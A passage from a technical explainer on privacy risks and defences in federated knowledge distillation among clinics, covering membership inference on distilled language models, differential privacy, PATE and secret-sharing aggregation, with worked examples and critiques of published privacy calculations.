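Zhang and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that leaks most. They added noise to one block of the student at a time and used the change in loss as a membership score. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, the AUC ranged from about 0.50 to over 0.65 across blocks. They call the 5th block the leakiest and the 34th harmless in their introduction, but reverse the two in their detailed analysis. In OPT-1.3B, the middle blocks leaked most. A user of the public website couldn't run this test, because it needs the student's weights.

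*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared 12 published teacher–student pairs. Attacks were about equally accurate on teachers and students overall, but on students they were more accurate for members and less accurate for non-members. That difference could be due to where the attack's threshold fell. Cui and colleagues also treat the teacher's training data as the student's, so their result is weak evidence about a student that trains only on public text.

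### Text that a student can recite

A student can reveal that a record was in the teacher's data even if it can't reproduce the record. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured reproduction with the usual 50-token test, which checks whether a model continues a training text exactly. They fine-tuned each teacher on a million web texts and compared its student with a model of the same size trained directly on those texts.

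| Texts recited per 10,000 | Student | Same-size model without a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7 | 17 | 33 |
| Qwen-3 | 26 | 86 | 345 |
| OLMo-2 | 9 | 40 | 890 |

The students recited far less, even though they trained on the same private texts as their teachers. Students that train only on public texts should recite even less. In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the same-size model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. Almost everything the student recited was highly predictable text that the other two models had also memorised. Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to give each correct token a high probability, while soft labels allow less certain predictions.

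Students trained on text written by the teacher inherited 50 memorised texts instead of 18. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) reports a stronger effect. Students trained on a teacher's translations memorised more than models of the same size trained on the original data, by 3.4% for exact matches and 57% for a looser measure based on extraction.

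Whether this affects the clinics depends on what they send. As in the earlier example of the patient number, labels on a fixed public text can't pass on a whole memorised passage. If a clinic instead has its model draft full replies to the public questions, those replies can contain such a passage, and the student then trains on it.

Zhang and colleagues report that students reproduced exactly as many tokens as their teacher for 11.35% of the plotted records. This doesn't mean the students recited 11.35% of the private data, because a match could involve only a few tokens, which a model might reproduce without any help from the teacher. Classification and questions about a given text had the most reproduction but the lowest membership risk. The answer to a question about a given text is often in the text itself, so reproducing it may be weak evidence of what the model was trained on.

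### Students that learn from their own answers

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found far more leakage in on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer to a training question, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token of that answer, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. In the version they tested, the teacher also receives a reference answer that the student doesn't. They trained five students from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming, producing fifteen target models.

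Each test used 512 training records and 512 records not used in training. The Leaky attack has the target model write eight answers to a suspected question and measures the log-probability of each token. It then subtracts the highest log-probability that any of eight reference models gives the same token. The reference models were trained the same way, but without the suspected records. Only about 7% of the tokens in one mathematics test had a positive difference, so a plain average hides the signal. Leaky instead multiplies the negative differences by 0.04 before averaging. For example, if four tokens have differences of 0.6, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, the plain average is 0, but the Leaky score is (0.6 − 0.024)/4 = 0.144.

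The attack had an average AUC of 0.875 and found between 21% and 74% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the target. The strongest existing test on each target had an average AUC of 0.614 when it scored the reference answers and 0.826 when it scored the student's own answers, so most of the improvement came from using the student's answers. A version of the attack that uses only the words the model outputs, without their probabilities, still reached AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

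Lu and colleagues tested LoRA alone and LoRA with differentially private training as defences on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Differentially private training limits each record's effect on the weights and adds noise, and they used an ε of about 8.

| Training of the student | Members found at 1% FPR: maths, medicine, code | Gain in test score (points): maths, medicine, code |
|---|---|---|
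| Full fine-tuning | 41.8%, 74.0%, 43.4% | 5.00, 3.98, 0.57 |
| LoRA | 9.8%, 26.8%, 14.6% | 2.50, 2.46, 0.14 |
| LoRA with differential privacy | 1.4%, 2.3%, 2.7% | 1.67, 0.04, 0.07 |

Differential privacy brought the attack close to random guessing, but it also removed nearly all the benefit of training on medicine and code. The mathematics gain of 1.67 points is four more correct answers out of 240, which could be chance. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is too weak to explain the protection, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

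These leakage rates don't carry over to the clinics. In on-policy distillation, the student trains several times on each question from the private records, while the teacher reads the private answers. A clinic's model labels public questions, and the private messages can affect those labels only through the model's weights. The two setups would be more alike if a clinic put private messages in its model's prompt while labelling, because the model would then be reading private text, as the teacher does.

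### How far averaging dilutes one clinic

Each of these students had one teacher, but the authority's student has five. Jagielski and colleagues left attacks on students with several teachers to later work, and no one seems to have published a membership test on a language model trained on several clients' averaged labels yet.

The closest measurement is of traits passing from clients' models to a student model. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) gave three clients' models different preferences, for cats, pasta and maple trees. Each model continued 40,000 lists of random numbers, and one student trained on all the lists. On average, each client's model named its favourite 97.5 percentage points more often than the base model did. The student learned all three preferences and named the favourites 94.6 points more often than the base model, on average.

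A trait unique to one client out of three thus survived almost intact, which is more than theory predicts. Fenoglio and colleagues prove that if the clients' weights change only slightly, a student trained on their averaged logits ends up with the average of their weight changes, except for changes that don't affect the logits on the public inputs. Suppose the base model names cats in 1% of its answers and the client's model in 99%. With a third of that change in log-odds, the student would name cats in only 18% of its answers.

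In a second test, ten clients learned school mathematics from samples of the same exercises. They answered 58.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 10.2% for the base model and 32.2% for the student, so the student improved a little under half as much as the clients. Neither test measured whether individual records leaked, and Fenoglio and colleagues claim no privacy guarantee.

As a rough calculation for a single message, suppose that having it in the first clinic's files raises that clinic's score for it by 2.8 standard deviations, measured across training runs. Averaging the scores of five clinics divides the rise by 5. If the clinics' scores vary independently, averaging also divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt 5$, so the rise is still 1.25 standard deviations. The table shows how many members an attacker would find at a 1% false-positive rate if the scores follow a normal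 distribution and the student reproduces the average perfectly.

| What the student learns from | Rise in standard deviations | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own labels | 2.80 | 68% |
| Plain average of 5 clinics | 1.25 | 14% |
| Plain average of 50 clinics | 0.40 | 3% |
| Average of 5, with 60% of the weight on this clinic | 2.66 | 63% |
| Average of 5, where the other four always give the same score | 2.80 | 68% |

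Protection is moderate with five clinics and strong with fifty, but weighting clinics by data size can remove nearly all of that protection. A large clinic still has some protection of its own, because a single message usually has less effect on a model trained on many.

The last row describes a class that only one clinic has seen. In the earlier billing example, clinic 2 gives billing a probability of 0.90 and the other four give it 0.05, so the average is 0.22. The other four have no billing messages, so their 0.05 hardly changes from one training run to the next. Anyone who can guess that value can recover clinic 2's probability from the average, as 5 × 0.22 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.90. Anyone who also knows that only clinic 2 handles billing can attribute whatever the student has learned about billing to that clinic. Such an attribution would matter far more if the class were addiction treatment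 and only one clinic offered it.

Averaging protects best where the clinics agree. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) explains that when nearly all teachers with separate data choose the same label, that label doesn't depend on any one of them. A majority vote would hide clinic 2's answer to the billing question, but the student would learn nothing about billing. The vote counts may also leak. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) describes an attacker who saw only the winning labels from such a system and accurately recovered the vote counts, which revealed membership of minority groups.

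Methods that help the student learn rare classes work by reducing this dilution. With FedCC's "unknown" entry, clinic 2's answer would get 71% of the weight on the billing question instead of 20%. FedMKT, which takes each text's label from a single client, doesn't dilute that client's answer at all.

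## Hard labels, perturbed labels and differential privacy

A clinic can limit what the authority learns by sending less detailed labels or by adding noise to them. Noise can come with a formal privacy guarantee, but the guarantee depends on a correct calculation, and some published calculations have gaps.

### Sending only the chosen class

A hard label leaves out the confidence that membership tests rely on. Suppose one private message raises the probability of "symptoms" on a public question from 0.27 to 0.31, while "appointment" stays ahead at about 0.50. The soft label changes, but the hard label is still "appointment". Hard labels can switch only on questions near the boundary between two classes, so a single message should leave most of a clinic's 10,000 hard labels unchanged.

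Abourayya and colleagues measured the difference on images. In their method, federated co-training (FedCT), five clients repeatedly exchange hard labels. They compared FedCT with systems in which clients share soft labels or weights, and with PATE, in which the clients vote once and only the winning labels are shared. The attacker trained its own models on data like the clients' and used them to infer which images a client had trained on. The table gives the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

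| What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | Chest X-rays | Brain scans | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Soft labels | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Weights | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Winning labels of a single vote (PATE) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Sharing hard labels loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, hard labels gave 77% accuracy, the same as sharing weights, while soft labels gave 70%. On house numbers, hard labels gave 91% and soft labels gave 73%. Soft labels did better only on the brain scans, where they gave 68% and hard labels gave 64%, and that test set had 53 images.

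The low AUC is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it is an average. An attack that identified 4% of the members with certainty and guessed on the rest would also score 0.52 (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5). In a clinic with 5,000 messages, that attack would identify 200 of them with certainty. Abourayya and colleagues warn that their measure can misjudge the risk for the most vulnerable records, and they report no TPR at a low false-positive rate. They also gave the attacker 500 attempts against shared weights but only one against labels, so part of the gap between those two rows comes from the difference in attempts.

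PATE, in the last row, releases only the outcome of a vote, which should reveal less than every client's own labels, yet its AUC was higher. Abourayya and colleagues suggest that PATE's clients overfit because they train to convergence before they label anything. The clinics also finish training before they label, so their hard labels may leak more than FedCT's. The GPT-2 experiments, in which hard labels gave better accuracy than shared weights, did not include any attack.

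### Rounding, smoothing and noise without a guarantee

A client that wants to keep sending soft labels can blur them, but a high temperature or smoothing won't protect them from the federator, because both are reversible. Smoothing mixes each label with a uniform distribution. With 20% smoothing, the label 0.23, 0.05, 0.63 and 0.09 becomes 0.23, 0.09, 0.55 and 0.12. A federator that knows the smoothing rate can undo this by subtracting 0.05 from each entry and dividing by 0.8. Smoothing the correct answers during a client's training is different because it changes the model itself, and it can weaken privacy. Lukas Struppek and colleagues found in 2024 that it made image classifiers easier to invert, so attackers could reconstruct more recognisable images of a class.

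Rounding does destroy information. Gong, Sharma and colleagues, in *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, combined it with noise in a one-shot procedure much like the clinics'. Each client finishes training, labels a public set once, and rounds its logits to $S$ levels. The combined logit for class $c$ is

$$\hat z^{c} = \sum_k \omega_k^c \, Q(z_k^c; S) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma).$$

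Here $Q$ is a rounding function, $\omega_k^c$ is client $k$'s share of all private examples of class $c$, and the last term is noise from a Laplace distribution of scale $1/\gamma$. With $S = 200$ and logits between −10 and 10, the steps are 0.1 wide, so a logit of 2.03 becomes 2.1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended very little on $S$, even at $S = 20$. Stronger noise lowered accuracy, but a larger public set offset much of the drop.

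The method also worked on text. Ten clients fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the four-topic AG News data and on SST2, a set of film-review sentences.

| Test accuracy | AG News | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| One client alone (average) | 86.3% | 74.8% |
| Weight averaging | 92.0% | 87.1% |
| Rounded, noisy logits, sent once | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| One model on all the pooled data | 93.1% | 90.1% |

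So for classification with a pretrained model, coarse labels can lose almost no accuracy. Gong and colleagues claim a stronger privacy guarantee, but they state no ε and test no attack, and three features of the method make the claim doubtful. The formula adds noise to the combined logits, so a server that combines them receives each client's rounded logits without noise. The weights $\omega_k^c$ depend on how many examples of each class every client has, which is the information that the class-mix attack tries to infer. The noise is also small for a formal guarantee. If one record could shift a client's logit anywhere between −10 and 10, and the client has a fifth of the weight, the combined logit could move by 4. Noise of scale 1 then gives an ε of 4 for a single entry, or 16 for a question with four classes. The real shift from one record is surely far smaller, but nobody has proved how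 small.

Wan and colleagues tested Laplace and Gaussian noise against their copying attack and found that the noise lowered the client model's accuracy, but the stolen copy was still at least as accurate as the client's model. On handwriting, Gaussian noise lowered the client model's accuracy from 83.4% to 74.7%, and the copy reached 74.8%. On house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the comparison setting, Laplace noise lowered the client model's accuracy from 71.1% to 65.2%, and the copy reached 67.6%.

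Averaging over clients partly cancels random noise, which gives the federator's legitimate training an advantage over copying a single client. With five clinics, though, averaging reduces independent noise only by a factor of 2.2.

### Perturbing the label where it hurts a copy most

FedLP (federated logit perturbation), the defence that Wan and colleagues propose, is designed to add a limited amount of noise where it most disrupts a thief's copy of the model. The client can't see that copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in. It draws one random number $Z$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each class in turn, it computes how much the stand-in's training gradients would change if $Z$ were added to that class's logit on every public text. It then sends the logits with $Z$ added to the class that changes the gradients most.

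If $Z$ is 0.8 and the chosen class is appointment, the logits 2.0, 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0 from the earlier example become 2.8, 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0, and the soft label changes from 0.23, 0.05, 0.63 and 0.09 to 0.40, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.07. The KL divergence between the two labels is 0.06, and Wan and colleagues prove that it is at most $Z^2/4$, here 0.16. They also prove that, for small perturbations of equal average size, concentrating the noise on the best class changes the gradients at least as much as spreading it over all classes. They note that a changed gradient does not directly determine how well an attack works.

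In their experiments, FedLP did better than ordinary noise. On handwriting, when the copy's accuracy was 70%, the clients lost about 8 fewer points of accuracy with FedLP than with Gaussian or Laplace noise. On house numbers, holding the copy to 61% lowered the clients' own accuracy by about 12 points, from 71% to about 59%, so the attacker's copy was still at least as accurate as the clients' models.

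The method also seems easy to undo, though the experiments don't test this. The client adds the same $Z$ to the same class on all 10,000 questions, so the federator only has to work out the class and one number. If one clinic's medication logits are about 0.8 higher than the other clinics' on every question, the federator can subtract 0.8. It can't tell whether the shift comes from $Z$ or from the clinic having many medication messages, so FedLP may slightly obscure the clinic's class mix. But FedLP doesn't change the differences between questions, which can still reveal individual records.

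FedLP is feasible for a four-class classifier, where a clinic computes five gradients per question. Trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would be infeasible.

### Noise during fine-tuning

The usual way to get differential privacy is to fine-tune with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step the clinic computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ messages in the batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

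$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

With $C = 1$, clipping scales a message's gradient of length 4 down to a quarter of its size. This most reduces the influence of unusual messages, which leave the largest traces. The noise then hides the remaining influence. A separate calculation converts $\sigma$, the batch size and the number of steps into a total ε.

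Once the model satisfies differential privacy, so does everything the clinic computes from it without using its files again, including labels. The clinic can label any number of questions at full precision, over any number of rounds, and ε stays the same as long as it doesn't train the model further. The clinic also adds the noise itself, so it doesn't have to trust the authority.

Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their attacks. Ten clients with similar class mixes trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the server ran the version of the membership test that uses the other clients as references.

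| Noise multiplier $\sigma$ | ε | Clients' accuracy | Members found at 1% FPR | Error of the class-mix estimate (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 59.1% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | over 5,000 | 41.3% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

The smallest amount of noise removed most of the measured leakage but lowered accuracy by ten points. An ε above 10,000 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, and neither does an ε of 231. Shi and colleagues did not rerun their stronger attack, which builds reference models from the client's own labels, so it is unproven whether the noise protects against stronger attacks.

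The very low accuracy figures come from small image models with little data and a clipping limit of 10, which was probably too high, since the noise grows with $C$. Pretrained language models can do much better. Da Yu and colleagues reported in 2021 on RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned with methods that, like LoRA, train only a small part of the model. It reached 87.8% accuracy at an ε of 6.7 on a three-class task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), compared with 90.2% without privacy.

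LoRA suits DP-SGD because it trains fewer weights, and the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. With $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and batches of 64, the clipped average gradient has a length of at most 1, while the noise has a length of about 1,300 for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 32 for the adapter with 4.2 million parameters. Training still works because most of that noise points in directions that hardly affect the model's answers.

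The amount of private data matters as much. In batches of 1,000, the noise on the adapter has a length of about 2. Yu's task has nearly 400,000 training examples, while a clinic may have a few thousand messages. The clinic can still use large batches, but then each message takes part in many more steps and uses up more of the privacy budget. In Lu and colleagues' on-policy distillation tests, LoRA with an ε of about 8 removed nearly all the benefit of training on medicine and code. A clinic would have to measure the drop in performance on its own data, which should be smaller for a four-class sorter than for a model that writes text.

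An ε of 7 or 8 is still far from safe, but it also gives more protection than the basic inequality suggests, because Gaussian noise limits attacks more tightly. After a single release with Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, no attack can find more than about 25% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. DP-SGD over many steps behaves similarly.

DP-SGD does not hide a client's class mix, because its guarantee covers individual records and the mix is a property of thousands of them. If 60% of a clinic's messages concern medication, a model trained with DP-SGD can learn this without violating the guarantee and reveal it through its labels. The errors in the last column rise with the noise, but this test is not very informative, because the clients' mixes were nearly even and guessing equal shares would already give an error of about 0.05.

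### Noise on each client's labels

A clinic can instead fine-tune normally and randomise the table before sending it. Abourayya and colleagues do this in DP-FedCT, the private version of their method. A client writes each hard label as a row of 0s with a single 1, so that "appointment" is (1, 0, 0, 0), and then flips random entries of the table.

The flips follow the XOR mechanism, designed for tables of zeros and ones in *Differentially Private Binary- and Matrix-Valued Data Query* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2021). The sensitivity $s$ is the largest number of entries that can change when one private record changes. The flips come from a distribution with adjustable parameters, and the mechanism is ε-differentially private if $s$ times the total size of those parameters is at most ε. A larger $s$ or a smaller ε therefore requires parameters closer to zero. When they are all zero, each entry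 flips with probability 1/2 and the table reveals nothing.

The guarantee therefore depends on knowing $s$. For FashionMNIST, with 50,000 public images, Abourayya and colleagues estimated $s$ by training on 100 datasets that each differed from a client's data in one record, comparing the resulting tables and taking the largest difference, about 3,000 entries. They report an ε of 0.1 with noise based on this estimate.

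Differential privacy has to hold for the most unusual patient as well as for typical ones, and the largest of 100 samples may not be the largest possible value. Abourayya and colleagues also give a worst case, in which one record could change all 50,000 labels and the same noise would give an ε of 0.1 × 50,000 / 3,000, or 5/3.

That figure should be twice as large. When a label changes from "appointment" to "medication", its row changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), so two entries differ. Ji and colleagues define sensitivity as the number of differing entries, as do Abourayya and colleagues. So 50,000 changed labels are 100,000 changed entries, and the worst-case ε is 10/3. By the basic inequality, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most 1.1% of members at ε = 0.1, 5.3% at ε = 5/3 and 28% at ε = 10/3.

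Their theoretical bound on the sensitivity has the same problem. It starts from a stability rate $r$, which is how much a model's loss on a training example rises on average when another example replaces it. On $n$ public texts, the expected number of changed predictions is then at most $m = rn$, and the actual number is at most

$$m + P\sqrt{(1-r)\,m} + \frac{P^2}{3},$$

rounded up, with a probability that determines $P$. For 10,000 texts, a rate of 0.01 and a probability of 95% ($P = 1.645$), this gives 118 changed labels, which are 236 changed entries. The bound also rests on an average over typical datasets. A patient whose message is unlike all the others can have far more influence than the average record, and the calculation treats the changes on different texts as independent, although they all come from the same change in the model.

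The reported accuracy also seems too high, because labels flipped often enough to give an ε of 0.1 carry almost no information. If a record can change an entry at all, that ε requires the entry to flip with a probability of at least 47.5%, whatever the sensitivity. If five clients agree on one of ten classes and each flips every entry independently with a probability of 47.5%, the correct class gets the most votes only about 14% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With a sensitivity of 3,000, the flip probability must be even closer to 50%. Yet DP-FedCT scored 86% on house numbers, ten points above a client that trains alone.

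The ε of 0.1 most likely covers only one exchange. The FashionMNIST clients trained for 20,000 steps and exchanged labels every 50, for a total of 400 exchanges, and the house-number task had 2,000. Fresh noise in each exchange partly averages out over time, which would explain the accuracy, but every exchange also adds to ε. Adding 0.1 per exchange gives a total ε of 40 for FashionMNIST and 200 for house numbers. Abourayya and colleagues derive the guarantee for one table and do not account for the privacy loss across rounds.

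Their own comparison supports this. If a procedure's total ε is 0.1, no attack on it can reach an AUC above 0.525. Their attack reached 0.70 on CIFAR-10 against weight averaging with noise, which they list at ε = 0.1. That would be impossible if 0.1 covered everything the attacker saw.

The clinics send only one table, which avoids the problem of many rounds, but labelling many questions still uses up the privacy budget. Suppose a clinic wants a worst-case ε of 8 for its whole table. It could use randomised response, sending the true class with a raised probability and any other class otherwise. If the budget is divided equally, each label gets an ε of 0.0008, and the clinic would send the true class 25.02% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Tighter accounting with a small $\delta$ raises this to about 25.3%. A proof that one message can change only a few labels would help a great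 deal, but none exists for fine-tuned language models.

### Noise on the vote

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), introduced by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in 2017, adds noise only after combining the clients' answers. Each client (a "teacher") trains on its own separate data and votes for one class per public text. An aggregator adds random noise to each class's vote count and releases only the class with the highest noisy count. The student trains on the released labels.

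The privacy calculation depends only on the teachers' votes, not on the neural networks that produce them. Changing one private record can affect only one teacher, which can at most move its vote from one class to another, changing two counts by 1 each. Adding Laplace noise of scale $b$ to the counts therefore gives an ε of $2/b$ per label, or 0.1 at a scale of 20. This bound holds however many of the teacher's records change, so it covers all of a clinic's records. However, a patient who has written to two clinics can affect two votes, which raises ε to as much as 0.2 per label at the same scale.

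The noise is the same size for five clients as for 250, so it is more likely to change the winning class when there are few clients. The table shows how often the majority class still wins under noise of scale 20 when 80% of the clients vote for one of four classes and 20% for another.

| Clients | Votes | Right winner released | ε per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 29% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 40 to 10 | 68% | 0.1 |
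| 250 | 200 to 50 | 99.8% | 0.1 |

With five clinics, the released labels are almost random. Reducing the noise to a scale of 0.5 would preserve the majority label in a 4 to 1 vote about 99% of the time, but it would raise the privacy loss to an ε of 4 per label.

The cost also grows with the number of labels. By simple addition, 10,000 labels at 0.1 each have a total ε of 1,000. That is too pessimistic, because the unlucky outcomes that reveal the most rarely occur on every label. If the clinics accept a small $\delta$, the total for $k$ labels is at most

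$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \frac{k\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With δ = 0.00001, this gives ε = 98 for 10,000 labels, which is still useless, and ε = 5.3 for 100 labels. PATE therefore works best when the student needs few labels, and a pretrained student should need fewer than one trained from scratch.

A more refined calculation takes the votes into account. When 240 of 250 teachers agree, the winning label hardly depends on any one of them, so releasing it adds much less than 0.1 to ε. In the original experiments, with 250 teachers and noise of scale 20, releasing 100 labels for handwritten digits gave an ε of 2.04, compared with 10 when counting 0.1 per label, and the student reached 98.0% accuracy. For house numbers, 1,000 labels gave an ε of 8.19 instead of 100, with 90.7% accuracy. A group that uses this method can't simply publish its ε, because the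 value depends on the private votes and can reveal something about them.

Abourayya and colleagues also ran the private version of PATE with five teachers. It lost at most four points of accuracy compared with PATE without noise, and the attack's AUC fell only from about 0.59 to 0.57. They don't report its ε, but noise that leaves a five-way vote nearly intact has to be small, so the privacy guarantee can't have been strong.

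Abourayya and colleagues point out that PATE protects the teachers from whoever sees the student or its labels, but assumes that the aggregator is trustworthy. For the clinics, the aggregator would be the health authority, which would see every clinic's vote before adding noise. PATE could therefore protect patients from visitors to the authority's website, but not from the authority itself unless someone else, or a cryptographic protocol, counted the votes and added the noise.

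Voting works poorly for models that write text, because the votes would scatter over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In 2024, James Flemings and colleagues proposed an alternative that closely resembles the clinics' set-up. Several models, each fine-tuned on separate private data, predict the next token. The method pulls each model's probabilities towards those of the public base model, averages the results and samples one token from the average. The sampling supplies the randomness, so the method needs no further noise. On large datasets, Flemings and colleagues reported better predictions than DP-SGD at an ε of 8.

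A simplified version shows where the privacy comes from. Suppose each clinic's probability for every token must stay within a factor of $e^{0.1}$ of the base model's. A token that the base model gives 0.20 can have a probability between 0.18 and 0.22. Replacing one of $n$ clinics' models changes the average by a factor of at most $1 + (e^{0.2}-1)/n$, so ε per token is 0.043 for five clinics and 0.0022 for a hundred. For 10,000 sampled tokens, the formula above gives a total ε of 30 for five clinics and 1.1 for a hundred.

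Even then, 10,000 tokens make up only 39 texts of 256 tokens, and a model that may differ from the base model by no more than about 10% on any token can pass on little of what it learned from a clinic's data. A looser limit would let the student learn more but reduce privacy. Whoever averages the probabilities also sees each clinic's distribution, so here too the clinics would need someone other than the authority to do the averaging.

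## Showing the federator only the sum of the labels

Most of the attacks on a clinic's class mix, records and model start from that clinic's own table of labels. The health authority doesn't need the separate tables, because training on the averaged labels gives the same loss as training on all five sets. Cryptographic protocols for secure aggregation can give the authority the sum of the tables while keeping each table hidden.

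### Splitting a label into shares

One such protocol uses secret sharing. Suppose clinic 1 labels a public question "appointment", so its entry for that class is 1. The clinic picks a random number $r$ and forms the line $f(x) = 1 + rx$ modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. It keeps $f(1)$ and sends $f(2)$ to clinic 2, $f(3)$ to clinic 3, and so on. Each value is a share of the entry.

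A single share reveals nothing about the entry, because for every share there is exactly one $r$ that fits an entry of 0 and exactly one that fits an entry of 1. Two shares determine the line, and its value at $x = 0$ is the entry.

All five clinics do this. The table shows their shares if their entries are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

| | Entry | Random number | Share for clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 | Clinic 4 | Clinic 5 |
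|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From clinic 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| From clinic 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| From clinic 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| From clinic 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| From clinic 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Sum modulo 7** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The sum of the five lines is also a line, $F(x) = 4 + 4x$ modulo 7. Each clinic adds up the shares in its column, which gives it one point on that line. If clinics 1 and 2 send the authority their values, $F(1) = 1$ and $F(2) = 5$, the slope is $5 - 1 = 4$ and the value at $x = 0$ is $1 - 4 = -3$, which is 4 modulo 7. The authority learns that four clinics chose "appointment" but not which four.

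The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible sum, or the sum wraps around. A modulus of seven is enough for five hard labels. Soft labels with 256 levels per entry need a modulus above 1,275, which takes 11 bits per entry instead of 8. The clinics also need channels that the authority can't read. If the authority relayed the shares unencrypted, it could reconstruct every label.

The survey by Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), *SoK*, describes pairwise masking, a method that needs less communication. Each pair of clinics agrees on a random number, which one adds to its entry and the other subtracts. If clinics 1 and 2 both have an entry of 1 and agree on 5, then working modulo 7 they send 6 and 3, which add up to the correct total of 2. Each clinic sends only one masked table. But if clinic 2 drops out after the masks are set, clinic 1's mask stays in the sum, so practical versions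 need a recovery step.

### Fetching one objective without naming it

The protocol by Egger and colleagues uses secure aggregation and also hides the federator's objective from the clients. Their example is fine-tuning a language model for one of several known tasks, such as sentiment analysis, article classification or question classification. Every client labels the public set once per task and shares all the tables of labels with the other clients. The federator then fetches the summed labels for one task by private information retrieval, a family of methods for reading one item from a database without revealing which one.

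Suppose the two candidate objectives are sorting messages by topic and sorting them by urgency, and the authority wants the topic sorter. For topic, the clinics hold the points on $4 + 4x$ from the table above. For urgency, suppose the summed entry is 2 and the random numbers also add up to 2, so the clinics hold points on $2 + 2x$.

The authority forms one query line per objective. The line for the objective it wants has a constant term of 1, the other has a constant term of 0, and both have random slopes. For example, if the authority wants topic and the slopes are 1 and 2, the lines are $1 + x$ for topic and $2x$ for urgency. Clinic $i$ receives the values of both lines at $x = i$, multiplies each by its own point for that objective, and returns the sum of the two products.

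| | Point for topic | Point for urgency | Query for topic | Query for urgency | Answer modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 → 3 |
| Clinic 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 15 + 24 = 39 → 4 |
| Clinic 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 + 6 = 14 → 0 |

The three answers are points on the curve

$$A(x) = (4+4x)(1+x) + (2+2x)(2x) \equiv 4 + 5x + x^2 \pmod 7.$$

At $x = 0$ the urgency part is zero because its query line has no constant term, so the topic sum remains. The authority can compute this value from any three answers. For clinics 1, 2 and 3, it is $3A(1) - 3A(2) + A(3) = 9 - 12 + 0 = -3$, which is 4 modulo 7.

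Clinic 1 sees only the query values 2 and 2. If the authority had wanted the urgency sorter, slopes of 2 and 1 would have produced the same pair, and the two cases are equally likely. But if clinics 1 and 2 compare their queries, they can draw both lines, see which one passes through 1 at $x = 0$, and learn the objective. They could also pool their shares to reconstruct any other clinic's entry, so this version is secure against one curious clinic but not against two.

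### What the two constructions cost

In this simple construction, each clinic sends every other clinic one share per public text and objective, and then three answers are sent per text. Egger and colleagues measure the communication in label vectors with one entry per class. For $n$ clinics, $T$ objectives and $s$ public texts, the total is $T s\,n(n-1) + 3s$.

Their more efficient construction halves the number of shares by packing two questions into one polynomial, $f(x) = y_\ell + x\,y_{\ell+1} + x^2 r$, where $y_\ell$ and $y_{\ell+1}$ are the labels for two consecutive questions. The answers lie on a curve of degree four, so the federator needs five answers to recover two sums, and the total is $T\frac{s}{2}n(n-1) + \frac{5s}{2}$. The table shows both totals for five clinics, ten objectives and 10,000 questions.

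| Construction | Shares between clinics | Answers to the authority | Total vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per polynomial | 2,000,000 | 30,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Two questions per polynomial | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 1,025,000 |

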